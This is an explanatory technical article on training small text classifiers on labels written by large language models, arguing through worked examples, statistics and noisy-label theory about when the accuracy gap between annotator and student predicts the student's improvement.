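# Training on LLM-generated labels: why the accuracy gap between annotator and pretrained model can matter more than label accuracy

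## Training a model on labels written by a language model

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into categories, such as emails into spam and not spam, or news stories into sport, politics and business. Most classifiers learn from texts already labelled with a category. People used to write nearly all of these labels, but now a large language model (LLM) such as GPT or Claude often writes them. An engineer gives the LLM written instructions describing the categories, the LLM labels a few thousand texts, and a second, usually much smaller model is trained on the labelled texts. Depending on the field, researchers call this knowledge distillation, weak supervision or teacher-student learning.

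Some of the LLM's labels are wrong. A batch of labels can be judged by the share that is correct, or by comparing the LLM's accuracy with that of the model that will train on them. Labels that are 80 percent correct might greatly improve a model that is right 50 percent of the time, but might damage one that is already right 90 percent of the time. If so, the accuracy gap between the two models could matter more than the accuracy of the labels.

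### From unsorted tickets to a trained classifier

An IT help desk has to send each employee's request, or ticket, to the right team. Gupta (2026), in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*, used a public collection of 47,837 tickets in eight categories, including Access, Hardware, Purchase and Miscellaneous. A company with a similar collection of unlabeled tickets could follow the workflow that Pangakis and Wolken (2024), in *Knowledge Distillation in Automated Annotation*, proposed for social scientists.

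People first label a small sample by hand. The engineer treats these gold labels as correct and scores all other labels against them. The engineer then writes a prompt that lists and explains the eight categories and asks for one category per ticket, and compares the LLM's answers with the gold labels to find problems with the prompt. Once the answers look good enough, the LLM labels a larger batch. Pangakis and Wolken used 250 hand-labeled texts per task and had the LLM label 1,000 more. An LLM used this way is called the annotator. It usually gets no task-specific training, only instructions and perhaps a few examples in the prompt.

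The model that trains on the annotator's labels is the student. It does not start from nothing. Its developers have already pretrained it on a large body of general text, typically by hiding words and adjusting the model until it predicts them well, so its weights (the numbers that determine its output) carry a good deal of information about language. They carry none about this company's eight queues, and fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on labelled examples, has to supply that. Many students are encoders such as BERT and DistilBERT, which turn a text into a list of numbers instead of writing a reply. The engineer attaches a small extra layer, the classification head, that converts those numbers into a probability for each category. For N tickets x₁ … x_N with annotator labels ỹ₁ … ỹ_N, fine-tuning looks for the weights that make this quantity as small as possible:

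−(1/N) · Σ log p(ỹᵢ | xᵢ)

Here p(ỹᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the student assigns to the annotator's label for ticket i. The formula doesn't use the gold label, so when the annotator misfiles a ticket, training pushes the student towards misfiling that ticket and similar ones.

The last step is to test the student on gold-labeled tickets that were not used in training. Pangakis and Wolken held back 1,000 texts per task for this test. Testing against the annotator's labels would only measure how well the student imitates the annotator, including its mistakes.

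Kurniawan, Okamoto and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Weak Annotation for Cybersecurity Tweet Classification*, trained classifiers to pick out tweets that report a concrete cyber threat. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight LLM, first labelled 11,451 tweets from a written definition alone. Four encoders, all pretrained on cybersecurity text, were then trained on those labels and reached accuracies of 0.907 to 0.918 on 400 gold-labelled tweets. Llama had scored 0.9025 on a different gold sample of the same size, which is about level with the encoders given such small samples. The same encoders reached 0.921 to 0.945 when trained on 1,497 tweets labelled by experts. But labelling all 11,451 tweets with the LLM cost less than 70 cents, including trials of two other candidate annotators.

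### Why train a student at all

The main reason to train a student on 1,000 LLM-labelled tickets, rather than have the LLM label all the tickets, is cost at volume. Pangakis and Wolken mention a study of 6.2 million tweets, each labelled on four dimensions, which would have cost nearly $9,000 with GPT-4. *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification* (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026) found that, at January 2026 prices, a million requests cost between $5 and $33 with fine-tuned encoders, and between $192 and $2,702 with GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

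The encoders were usually faster as well, though on long film reviews GPT-4o's median response time was shorter than that of two of the three. A company can also protect privacy by running an encoder on its own machines, so that employees' messages don't go to an outside provider. The batch for labelling still does, unless the annotator runs locally too.

The language-tutoring company Preply faced this decision on a harder task, marking which grammar concepts a learner uses in a sentence and whether each use is correct. It first prompted GPT-5.4, but this was too expensive to offer to everyone, so it trained a student with 0.8 billion weights on data that GPT-5.4 had annotated, reviewed and in part written. *Grammar Concept Annotation at Scale* (Celikik, Peleteiro Ramallo and Morales, 2026) reports that the student costs about one-sixteenth as much to serve. The student now handles all English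 learners on the platform.

### How common the practice is

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) describes LLM annotation as widespread beyond computer science, in medicine, psychology and social science, and notes that many studies never measure how well the LLM agrees with people. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) reviews 93 papers on LLM annotation in computational social science. Only 8 argue against using LLMs to annotate, and a large fraction recommend it without rigorous validation.

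Other LLM labels get into datasets without the buyer knowing. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from online crowdworkers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed LLM-written answers in their data. The number who received such answers is probably higher, because detection is unreliable and the more experienced researchers reported more cases.

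Annotators inside the AI industry also use LLMs to do their work. In September 2026, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media, reported that contractors hired to improve OpenAI's models had lost their jobs for this. The work includes rating and criticising ChatGPT's answers, and a single project can involve more than ten thousand people. Mercor, a firm that employs some of the contractors, said that its contracts strictly prohibit LLM use and that it removes anyone it catches. The report relies on internal documents and a few anonymous contractors, so it doesn't show what share of the work is affected. The case raises a concern about label quality because the model being trained is among the best available, and a chatbot that a contractor secretly consults may well be no better at the task.

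### Label accuracy, the gap and the gain

Label accuracy is the share of the annotator's labels that match the gold labels. Starting accuracy is the student's accuracy on the task before it trains on the annotator's labels, and final accuracy is its accuracy on gold test labels afterwards. Two differences follow:

gap = label accuracy − starting accuracy

gain = final accuracy − starting accuracy

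The gap can be measured before any training, so it could be useful for forecasting the gain. Computing it requires gold labels only for items on which the annotator and student disagree, since the rest cancel out.

With Gupta's support tickets, the same labels can produce very different gaps depending on which model is trained. The best LLM he prompted, Claude Haiku 4.5 with three examples per category, put 47.7 percent of 1,000 test tickets in the right category. This is low partly because the prompts gave the category names without definitions. A fresh encoder that guesses among the eight categories is right about 12.5 percent of the time, so its gap would be roughly +35 points. If the help desk already runs the DistilBERT classifier that Gupta fine-tuned on 33,486 of the dataset's existing labels, the gap is −40 points, because that classifier scored 87.9 percent on the same test tickets.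 Gupta did not train anything on the LLM's labels, so the gains in these two cases are unknown, though few engineers would expect them to be equal.

Accuracy before fine-tuning can be misleading, though. Preply's student initially found fewer than 0.3 percent of the gold annotations in full, largely because most of its output did not follow the required format. Such a score is a poor measure of how much English grammar the pretrained weights already encode. Two students that both start near zero can differ a lot in how readily they learn the task.

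### Random and systematic errors

Label accuracy counts every wrong label alike, and so does the gap. For the student, the kind of error matters as well.

Random errors are wrong labels that nobody could predict from the text. For example, an annotator might usually label requests for a replacement mouse as Hardware but occasionally label one as Storage or HR Support, with nothing in the wording to explain it. Across many such requests, Hardware is still the most common label, so the student can still learn the right rule.

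Systematic errors recur on similar inputs. Llama-3-8B, another model in Gupta's comparison, labelled 80 Access tickets as Hardware, including one that read "visual studio professional license". Gupta attributes this to the model relying on single words without their context. If the annotator keeps labelling licence requests as Hardware, nothing in the training data marks the label as a mistake, and the student can learn it as a rule.

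*How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* (November 2026) reports that corrupting a fifth of the labels systematically, by swapping easily confused categories, lowered a small encoder's accuracy by 7.4 points. That was more than twice the drop from corrupting the same share at random, although each figure comes from a single run. Real LLM annotators also make systematic errors. *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk* (2025) describes datasets on which the LLM did poorly on the rarer categories, as did the student trained on its labels. Pangakis and Wolken warn that a student will not correct the annotator's bias.

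### Three versions of the claim

The idea that the gap matters more than label accuracy can mean at least three things, and evidence for one doesn't necessarily support the others.

1. The sign version: the sign of the gap tells whether the labels help or hurt. A student improves if the annotator is better than it is, and gets worse if the annotator is worse.
2. The gain version: the size of the gain follows the gap more closely than it follows label accuracy.
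3. The final-accuracy version: final accuracy itself follows the gap, so that the student with the largest gap ends up as the best classifier.

Four imaginary help desks make the differences visible. All figures are percentages, and the gap is in percentage points.

| Help desk | Label accuracy | Starting accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 50 | +30 |
| B | 80 | 75 | +5 |
| C | 80 | 88 | −8 |
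| D | 90 | 88 | +2 |

Under the sign version, A, B and D should train on their labels and C should keep its classifier as it is. This version is the most useful in practice, and a student like C that improved after training on its labels would be evidence against it. That could happen if the annotator's errors are mostly random, because they may then average out. Work on weak-to-strong generalization, where a stronger student ends up better than the weaker model that labelled its data, is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

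The gain version ranks the help desks by how much they improve, with A first, then B, D and C. Label accuracy would put D first and tie the other three. Because this version compares two predictors, a strong correlation between gap and gain does not establish it unless label accuracy predicts gain less well on the same cases.

The final-accuracy version is a much stronger claim. It implies that A finishes above D, although D starts at 88 percent and has labels that are 90 percent right. Unless D's classifier gets worse, A would have to gain more than 38 points and finish more than 8 points above its own annotator. A large gap often just means that the student starts with low accuracy, and it would be surprising if that led to higher final accuracy.

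Much of the published evidence does not show whether the gap or label accuracy explains the results, because the students all start with the same accuracy. For example, on the larger of Preply's two benchmarks, the student trained on GPT-5.4's raw annotations found 41 percent of the gold annotations in full, against 59 percent for GPT-5.4. After the company cleaned the annotations and added synthetic examples, the same kind of student found 81 percent. Better training data clearly helped, but when starting accuracy is fixed, any rise in label accuracy raises the gap by the same amount, so the result fits either explanation. In an experiment with one annotator and many students, label accuracy is constant, so it cannot explain differences between students, and the gap varies only with starting accuracy. To separate the effects of the gap and label accuracy, an experiment has to vary both the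 annotator and the student's starting accuracy.

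## How the gap is defined, computed and measured

An engineer can find the gap by scoring the annotator and the student separately and subtracting one accuracy from the other. Comparing them item by item gives the same number and also shows where it comes from. Each item has one of four outcomes: both models are right, only the annotator is right, only the student is right, or both are wrong. With P for the share of items,

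label accuracy = P(both right) + P(annotator right, student wrong)

starting accuracy = P(both right) + P(annotator wrong, student right)

Subtracting removes the items that both models get right, and the items that both get wrong do not appear in either line. This leaves

gap = P(annotator right, student wrong) − P(annotator wrong, student right)

The gap therefore depends only on one-sided items, meaning those that exactly one of the two models gets right.

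With two categories, such as spam and not spam, one model must be right whenever the two disagree. Let d be the share of items on which they disagree, and q the share of those disagreements in which the annotator is right. The annotator alone is right on dq of the items and the student alone on d(1 − q), so

gap = dq − d(1 − q) = d(2q − 1)

The gap is positive when the annotator is right in more than half of the disagreements. It can't be larger than d, the share of items on which the two models disagree, so models that disagree on 5 percent of items are at most 5 points apart. With three or more categories, the models can disagree and both be wrong, but the formula still works if d counts only the items that exactly one model gets right.

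Here are two invented tasks with two categories and 1,000 items each.

| | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 840 | 450 |
| Only the annotator right | 60 | 300 |
| Only the student right | 80 | 100 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 150 |
| Label accuracy | 90% | 75% |
| Starting accuracy | 92% | 55% |
| Gap | −2 points | +20 points |

In task A, the models disagree on 140 items and the annotator is right on 60 of them, so the gap is 0.14 × (2 × 60/140 − 1) = −0.02. In task B, they disagree on 400 items and the annotator is right on 300, so the gap is 0.40 × (2 × 300/400 − 1) = +0.20.

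Task A's labels are 15 points more accurate, but only because both models get most of its items right. Replacing the 150 items in task B that both models get wrong with 150 that both get right would raise label accuracy to 90 percent, the same as in task A, and leave the gap at +20. When the models agree, the annotator's label is the answer the student would have given anyway, so it corrects nothing. This is why one might expect the gap to matter more than label accuracy.

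Statisticians have compared classifiers in this way since 1947, when McNemar published a test that uses only the items that exactly one of the two gets right. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) works through an example with 20 problems. Both methods solve 7 and both fail on 4, the new method alone solves 8, and the old one alone solves 1. The test ignores the 11 problems with the same outcome and computes the probability that nine tosses of a fair coin would split at least as unevenly as 8 to 1, which is about 4 percent.

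### Gain and gap share a term

A correlation between gain and gap across many annotator-student pairs would not be enough to confirm the gain version of the claim. Both are calculated by subtracting the student's starting accuracy, so a student that starts low will tend to have a large gap and a large gain, even if the annotator's labels had no influence on its final accuracy.

Biologists have the same problem when they subtract one reference measurement from two others. Fukutani, Hampton and colleagues (2026), in *When normalization induces correlation*, derived the correlation that results when the three original quantities are independent. With L, S and F for label, starting and final accuracy, their formula becomes

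correlation of gap and gain = Var(S) / √((Var(L) + Var(S)) × (Var(F) + Var(S)))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If all three accuracies vary equally, the result is 0.5. In simulations with 1,000 cases, Fukutani and colleagues saw correlations move from about zero to about 0.5 once they had subtracted the shared term. Larger samples did not help, and only made the estimates cluster more tightly around the misleading value. In real data on gene activity in human airway cells, subtracting one randomly chosen gene from all the others raised the average correlation between random pairs from 0.02 to 0.59.

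The artefact can be much larger than 0.5. Suppose the starting accuracies have a standard deviation of 20 points, because some students are fresh encoders and others are already fine-tuned, and the label and final accuracies each have a standard deviation of 5 points. The formula then gives a correlation between gap and gain of 400/425, or 0.94, even if the labels had no effect.

In the same imaginary data, label accuracy has zero correlation with gain because the two share no term. The gap does share a term with gain, so it would look like the better predictor even if labels had no effect. Starting accuracy alone would correlate with gain even more strongly. *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, an article on recovery after stroke, discusses the correlation between a patient's first score and the later change. If first and last scores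 are unrelated and equally spread, that correlation is −0.71, so the article uses −0.71 rather than zero as the null value. By the same arithmetic, if labels had no effect, the correlation with gain would be 0.71 for starting accuracy and 0.5 for the gap, ignoring the sign. If the gap doesn't predict gain better than starting accuracy does in a real dataset, the annotator's accuracy has added nothing to the prediction.

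One remedy that Fukutani and colleagues tested is to hold the shared term constant, which brought the correlations back to about zero. For students and annotators, an equivalent approach is to stop working with differences and fit

final accuracy = a + b × label accuracy + c × starting accuracy

Here b is the number of points by which final accuracy rises for each extra point of label accuracy, among students with the same starting accuracy. If labels have no effect, b is zero even if gap and gain correlate strongly. If gain depends only on the gap, c equals 1 − b, and if gain depends only on label accuracy, c equals 1. In the final-accuracy version, the student with the largest gap ends up most accurate, which requires c to equal −b. That is a strong claim, because it means a student that started one point higher would finish b points lower.

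### Students without a trained output layer

Estimating b and c separately requires starting accuracy to vary, but in much of the research on LLM labels it hardly does. The usual student is a pretrained encoder with a new classification head, whose weights are random until fine-tuning begins. Its accuracy therefore starts near chance, which is 50 percent with two equally common categories and 12.5 percent with eight.

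Within a single task, then, the gap is label accuracy minus a constant, so no experiment with such students can distinguish the two predictors. Comparing across tasks doesn't solve the problem, because the gap then changes with the number of categories and not with how much the encoder has learned. For example, labels that are 80 percent right give a gap of +30 points with two categories and +67.5 points with eight.

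Chance-level accuracy also understates what the pretrained model can do. *It's All in The [MASK]* (Clavié, Cooper and Warner, 2025) explains that a classification head needs substantial fine-tuning before it gives good results, but an encoder can give usable answers without being trained on the task. One way is to train it as a general skill to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and then have it judge whether "this ticket is about hardware" follows from the ticket. Another is to reuse the output layer from pretraining, which already predicts hidden words. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) gives the example of a film review, "I liked the movie", followed by "It was" and a blank. The review counts as positive if the encoder fills the blank with "good" or "nice", and as negative if it fills it with "bad" or "terrible". Reusing the output layer in this way adds few or no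 random weights.

Clavié and colleagues took the blank-filling approach further by training ModernBERT-Large, an encoder with 395 million weights, on 20 million examples of instructions with one-word answers. It then scored 43 percent on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions where guessing gives 25 percent. Trained on a different mix of examples, the same encoder scored 37 percent. *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* starts from Laya, a version of ModernBERT-Large with a trained layer for choosing among named options. Laya was right 69.4 percent of the time on that study's mixture of support-ticket and similar tasks before any fine-tuning on them.

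The tasks differ, so these scores are not directly comparable, but they show that one pretrained encoder can start at chance or far above it, depending on what its developers have trained on top. A researcher who wants to separate the gap from label accuracy could use students like Laya, or first fine-tune encoders on different amounts of gold-labelled data. Blank-filling is also possible, though Clavié and colleagues warn that swapping one answer word for a near-synonym can change accuracy considerably. The measured starting accuracy then partly reflects the choice of words.

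### How many gold labels are enough

Anyone who measures the gap on a sample of n gold-labelled items gets an estimate, and chance affects which items end up in the sample. To find the size of this error, score each item +1 if only the annotator is right, −1 if only the student is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the gap. The squared score is 1 on one-sided items and 0 on the rest, so its average is d. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, which gives

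standard error of the gap = √((d − gap²)/n)

This is a special case of the formula that *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends for comparing two language models on the same questions. The true gap lies within about two standard errors of the measured gap 95 percent of the time.

Suppose the engineer in task A has 200 gold labels. The standard error is √((0.14 − 0.0004)/200), or 2.6 points. If the sample shows the true gap of −2, the 95 percent interval runs from about −7 to +3, so the engineer can't tell which model is better. In task B, 50 gold labels give a standard error of √((0.40 − 0.04)/50), or 8.5 points, and an interval from about +3 to +37. A quarter as many labels are enough to suggest that the annotator is better, although the size of its lead remains very uncertain.

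Intervals like these are a little too narrow when the sample is small. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated thousands of small benchmarks and found that, with 100 questions, the standard 95 percent interval for one model's accuracy contained the true value only 92.5 percent of the time. When two models were compared on the same questions, the standard method also fell well short of 95 percent at small sample sizes. They recommend a Bayesian interval that accounts for the two models tending to get the same questions wrong. In task B, 50 typical items would include 15 that only the annotator gets right and 5 that only the student gets right. The normal approximation gives about a 2 percent chance of a split this uneven between two equally good models, while McNemar's exact test gives 4 percent.

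Small gaps require very large samples. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula for the number of items needed to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level:

items needed = 7.85 × (d − gap²)/gap²

For task B this is about 70 items, and for task A about 2,740. Kotawala also found that 11 of 40 model comparisons on a well-known public leaderboard had too few questions to meet this standard. The sign version depends on whether the gap is above or below zero, so any rule for adding machine labels only when the gap is positive will be hardest to apply when the gap is near zero, which is when engineers most need it.

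Small published gaps are also likely to be exaggerated. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) considers two models that agree on 90 percent of 500 test items and differ in accuracy by 2 points, a case close to task A. A significance test would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time. When it did, the measured difference would average about 4 points instead of 2.

Testing both models on the same items gives a more precise estimate of the gap, because an unusually hard sample lowers both scores. In Kotawala's leaderboard data, this required roughly half as many items as testing each model on its own sample. In tasks A and B it saves only about 15 percent, because the annotator's and student's errors overlap less.

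Having people label only the disagreements saves more labelling. Running both models on a large pool of unlabelled texts gives d, the rate at which they disagree, almost exactly and without any gold labels. With two categories, only q is left to estimate. If people label m randomly chosen disagreements, the standard error of the gap is 2d × √(q(1 − q)/m). In task A, 200 gold labels used this way give a standard error of 1.0 point instead of 2.6. In task B, 50 give 4.9 points instead of 8.5. However, this sample doesn't measure overall label accuracy, so it can't be used to compare the gap with label accuracy as a predictor.

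Sampling error also makes the shared-term artefact worse. If a gold sample happens to understate a student's starting accuracy, the measured gap goes up, and so does the measured gain if the researcher uses the same starting score for both. Measuring starting accuracy on two separate samples, one for each calculation, removes the part of the artefact caused by sampling error, but not the part caused by real differences between students.

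### Errors in the gold labels

More gold labels don't help if the gold labels themselves are wrong. On items where the annotator and student agree, a wrong gold label affects both scores equally and cancels out of the gap. Where they disagree and there are two categories, it takes a point from the model that was right and gives it to the one that was wrong. If a share e of the gold labels is wrong at random,

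measured gap = (1 − 2e) × true gap

Random errors in the gold labels make the gap look smaller than it is, but on average they don't change its sign. With 10 percent of gold labels wrong, task B's measured gap would be +16 instead of +20, and task A's would be −1.6 instead of −2.

Systematic errors in the gold labels can easily reverse which model appears more accurate. In task A, the student is ahead by only 20 items. If 11 of the 1,000 gold labels were wrong and all 11 errors favoured the student, the annotator would be the better model.

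Something similar happened in word sense disambiguation, the task of deciding which dictionary sense a word has in a sentence. "Study", for example, can mean an investigation or the report that describes it. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) scored each system's existing answers to 4,861 items against three versions of the gold labels: the original set, a 2022 correction, and the paper's own further correction. The table treats GPT-5.5 as the annotator and two specialised systems, SANDWiCH and ConSeC, as possible students.

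| Gold labels | GPT-5.5 | SANDWiCH | Gap to SANDWiCH | ConSeC | Gap to ConSeC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.4% | 86.6% | −1.2 | 81.8% | +3.6 |
| Corrected in 2022 | 91.8% | 86.1% | +5.7 | 84.2% | +7.6 |
| Corrected in 2026 | 95.6% | 85.2% | +10.4 | 84.9% | +10.7 |

Each system's answers are the same in every row. Under the sign version, training SANDWiCH on GPT-5.5's labels would not be recommended if the gap is measured with the original labels, but would be with either corrected set. The gap to ConSeC is positive in every row, but it triples.

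The 2026 correction favours LLMs to some extent. Three professional lexicographers reviewed the 363 items on which at least six of eight GPT-5.5 variants disputed the existing label, so any mistakes that GPT-5.5 shared with the gold labels stayed in place. The lexicographers could change a label only if at least two of them agreed on another sense. Philippov and colleagues point out that Claude Fable 5, which came out after they had chosen the items, gained 3.3 points from the correction, almost as much as GPT-5.5's 3.8. The change of sign doesn't depend on the correction, because it had already appeared with the 2022 labels, before GPT-5.5 existed.

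According to Philippov and colleagues, the LLMs' answers get closer to the experts' as the labels improve, while the specialised systems still share some of the old labels' errors. Any student that learned from the same source as its test labels could also share those labels' errors. Gupta's DistilBERT classifier, which was 40 points ahead of the best LLM on IT tickets, was trained and tested on labels from one collection. Any odd filing habits in that collection would have raised its score, though they are unlikely to explain such a large lead.

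Wrong gold labels are common enough to matter. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked 160 examples from each of four datasets for judging whether a text is factually consistent with its source, and found that between 6 and 21 percent of the labels were wrong. On the worst dataset, a group of LLMs had disagreed with 34 percent of the labels, and experts sided with the LLMs in about three-fifths of those cases. Here too the experts reviewed only items on which the LLMs disagreed with the label, so corrections could raise the LLMs' scores but never lower them. To measure a gap, it is fairer to review the items on which annotator and student disagree, without telling reviewers which model gave which answer, so that corrections can favor either model.

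Some test sets have no human labels. In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, one LLM wrote the test items and their labels, and a second LLM from another family disputed 3.5 percent of the labels. The fine-tuned encoder disagreed with the test label on 39.9 percent of the disputed items, compared with 12.2 percent of the others. If the second LLM was right every time, wrong test labels accounted for about 1.4 points of the encoder's 13-point error rate, and about 2 points of its measured accuracy came from matching wrong labels.

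The worst choice of gold labels is the annotator's own output. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025) simulated this for radiology in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, using 10,000 cases, 1,000 of them diseased. In one scenario, the LLM finds every diseased case but also marks 10 percent of the 9,000 healthy cases as diseased, which adds 900 false positives. A perfect diagnostic model then appears to detect only about 53 percent of diseased cases, because it flags 1,000 of the 1,900 cases the LLM marked.

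The LLM's labels in that scenario are 91 percent accurate overall, so the true gap, the LLM's accuracy minus the perfect model's, is −9 points. If both are scored against the LLM's labels instead, the LLM gets 100 percent and the perfect model gets 91, so the measured gap is +9 points. No student can outscore an annotator tested on its own labels, so a gap measured this way can't be negative.

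## Theory: which wrong labels a student copies and which it averages out

Random and systematic errors count equally in label accuracy and the gap, but they affect a student differently. Mathematical results show how many extra examples a student needs to make up for random errors, and when it copies systematic errors or corrects them.

### Random errors cost examples

Suppose there are two categories, 0 and 1, and the annotator flips each correct label with probability η, whatever the text. Let x be the text, y the correct label and ỹ the annotator's label. The annotator writes a 1 if the correct label is 1 and it doesn't flip it, or if the correct label is 0 and it does:

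P(ỹ = 1 | x) = (1 − η) P(y = 1 | x) + η (1 − P(y = 1 | x)) = (1 − 2η) P(y = 1 | x) + η

Subtracting one half from both sides gives

P(ỹ = 1 | x) − ½ = (1 − 2η) × (P(y = 1 | x) − ½)

If η is below one half, 1 − 2η is positive and both differences have the same sign. The best possible classifier puts each text in its more probable category, so the flips don't change it. With η = 0.27, the annotator still gives a 1 to a text that certainly belongs to category 1 73 percent of the time. If a text's wording always determines its category, a student with enough examples could approach 100 percent accuracy using labels that are 73 percent right.

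A student needs more examples when its labels are randomly flipped. The flips multiply each label probability's difference from one half by 1 − 2η, and sampling error falls only with the square root of the number of examples, so the student needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many. For η = 0.27 that is 1/0.46², or 4.7, so 4,700 of these labels are roughly as useful as 1,000 correct ones. The factor is 1.6 at an error rate of 10 percent and 25 at 40 percent, and at 50 percent the labels carry no information.

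*Learning with Noisy Labels* (Natarajan et al., 2013) proves a bound that scales in this way. The paper adjusts the training loss for the flip rate η, and its upper bound on the student's extra error then contains a term proportional to 1/(1 − 2η). For common types of model, this term shrinks as one over the square root of the number of examples. The actual extra error can be lower than the bound.

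### Random errors that are unevenly spread

Real annotators seldom err equally often in both directions. One that looks for tweets about cyber threats might miss 40 percent of the threats and never raise a false alarm. Natarajan and colleagues show that the best classifier for such labels no longer uses one half as its threshold. It predicts a threat only if the true probability exceeds

(½ − false alarm rate) / (1 − false alarm rate − miss rate)

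which here is 0.5/0.6, or 83 percent. A student trained on these labels would learn to reject a tweet that has a 70 percent chance of describing a threat. Clear-cut tweets are unaffected. The engineer can move the threshold back by giving the labelled threats more weight in training, in this case 7 to 3.

With more categories, random errors can be far more common without changing the best classifier, as long as they spread evenly over the wrong categories. The correct category then remains the most frequent label as long as the annotator does better than guessing. *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022) proves that neural networks can reach the best possible accuracy under these conditions, given unlimited data. Suppose an annotator sorts help-desk tickets into eight categories and is right only 20 percent of the time. If its errors are evenly spread, each wrong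 category gets about 11 percent of the labels, so the correct one is still the most common. These labels could in principle train an excellent classifier, but it would take a great many of them.

The annotator's error rate can also vary from text to text. *Classification with imperfect training labels* (Cannings, Fan and Samworth, 2018) showed that with two categories, the best classifier stays the same if, on every text, the annotator is equally likely to flip either label and does so less than half the time. If the highest flip rate on any text is ρ, the student's excess error on correct labels is at most 1/(1 − 2ρ) times its excess error on the annotator's labels. For students that can only form certain classifiers, *Making Risk Minimization Tolerant to Label Noise* (2014) derives a limit of the same factor times the best such classifier's error rate. With flip rates of up to 40 percent,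 the factor is five, so if that classifier has an error rate of 2 percent, the student's is at most 10 percent.

Some students do not benefit from averaging. Cannings and colleagues simulated two categories, containing 90 and 10 percent of cases, and flipped 30 percent of the labels at random. With plenty of data, a nearest-neighbour classifier and a support vector machine stayed fairly close to the lowest possible error rate, 7 percent. Linear discriminant analysis, an older method that estimates how common each category is, stayed above that rate even with large samples. The flips raise the smaller category's share of the labels from 10 to 34 percent, so the method overestimates how common that category is, and more data does not correct the error.

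### The ceiling set by the most likely label

An LLM's mistakes are usually systematic. With output randomness turned off, it gives nearly the same answer every time for the same text and prompt, so its labels are close to a fixed function of the text. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that common models of label noise don't fit this case, because the error rate on each text is either 0 or 1. On texts the annotator always gets wrong, the rate is well above one half, so the results for random errors don't guarantee that a student will average these errors out.

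A student that can represent the annotator's function and has enough examples will learn that function, including its mistakes. Training rewards agreement with the annotator's labels, and no classifier matches them more closely than the function that produced them.

Many annotators fall between these extremes because they label some texts consistently but not others. With unlimited examples, a flexible student learns the annotator's most likely label for each text. The student's highest possible accuracy is the share of texts on which that label is correct, which can be higher or lower than label accuracy. Here are three invented annotators for a task with two categories.

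| Annotator's errors | Pattern | Label accuracy | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Right 73% of the time on every text | 73% | 100% |
| Systematic | Always right on 90% of texts, always wrong on 10% | 90% | 90% |
| Mixed | Right 95% of the time on 80% of texts, and 40% of the time on the other 20% | 84% | 80% |

The student can reach the highest accuracy when it learns from the annotator with the least accurate labels. A student of the mixed annotator can't even match that annotator's accuracy. The mixed annotator gives hard texts the wrong label more often than the right one, so a student that learns the most likely label gets all of these texts wrong, whereas the annotator got 40 percent right.

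Whether the sign version of the claim holds therefore depends on the type of label error. In the earlier example, help desk C's classifier was 88 percent accurate and its labels were 80 percent accurate. If all the label errors are systematic and the student copies them in full, the gap and the gain are both −8 points, and both the sign version and the gain version hold. If the errors are random, C's classifier could improve despite the negative gap, contrary to the sign version.

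Neither case supports the final-accuracy version of the claim. The student's accuracy ceiling depends on the annotator's most likely labels and on what the student can represent. It doesn't depend on the student's starting accuracy, so a low start can't raise it.

Whether an annotator's error behaves as random or systematic depends partly on whether the student can distinguish the texts that the annotator treats differently. If an annotator labels every software licence request as Hardware, the mistake Llama-3-8B made on at least one of Gupta's tickets, a student that can't separate these requests from other Access tickets, most of which are labelled correctly, will put them all under Access. It won't copy the mistake, but a student that recognises licence requests as a group can learn to label them Hardware. A student with limited flexibility learns the closest match it can form to the annotator's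 most likely labels, and this match may be more or less accurate than the labels.

### Patterns before exceptions

A pretrained student may also resist mistakes that it could represent, because it learns common patterns first. Examples that follow a common pattern push the weights in similar directions during training, while isolated wrong labels push them in unrelated directions. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) describes networks that at first predict the correct category even for many examples with wrong labels, and only later memorise the wrong labels. It proves that the same sequence occurs in simple linear models.

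Pretraining makes the early stage easier because the student's features already capture many of the distinctions the task needs. *Memorisation versus Generalisation in Pre-trained Language Models* (2021) fine-tuned BERT on data with up to half of the labels wrong and found three phases. The model quickly learns the general patterns, then changes little for a while without fitting most of the wrong labels. Finally, it memorises the wrong labels, and its accuracy on new data falls. The second phase lasts long enough that exactly when training stops matters little. A pretrained image network, tested for comparison, began memorising wrong labels immediately.

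Training fewer weights also helps. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) cites earlier work in which methods that train only a small set of weights were generally more robust than full fine-tuning at error rates of 20 to 60 percent. Its explanation is that having fewer adjustable weights reduces the model's capacity to memorise.

Much of this evidence comes from errors that researchers planted at random, but a systematic error is a pattern, and the student may learn it early if its pretrained features make the pattern easy to express. For example, a few licence requests labelled Hardware look like exceptions if pretraining has placed licence requests close to other requests for access. But if pretraining has placed "visual studio" close to computer equipment, the student can learn the wrong rule as easily as the right one.

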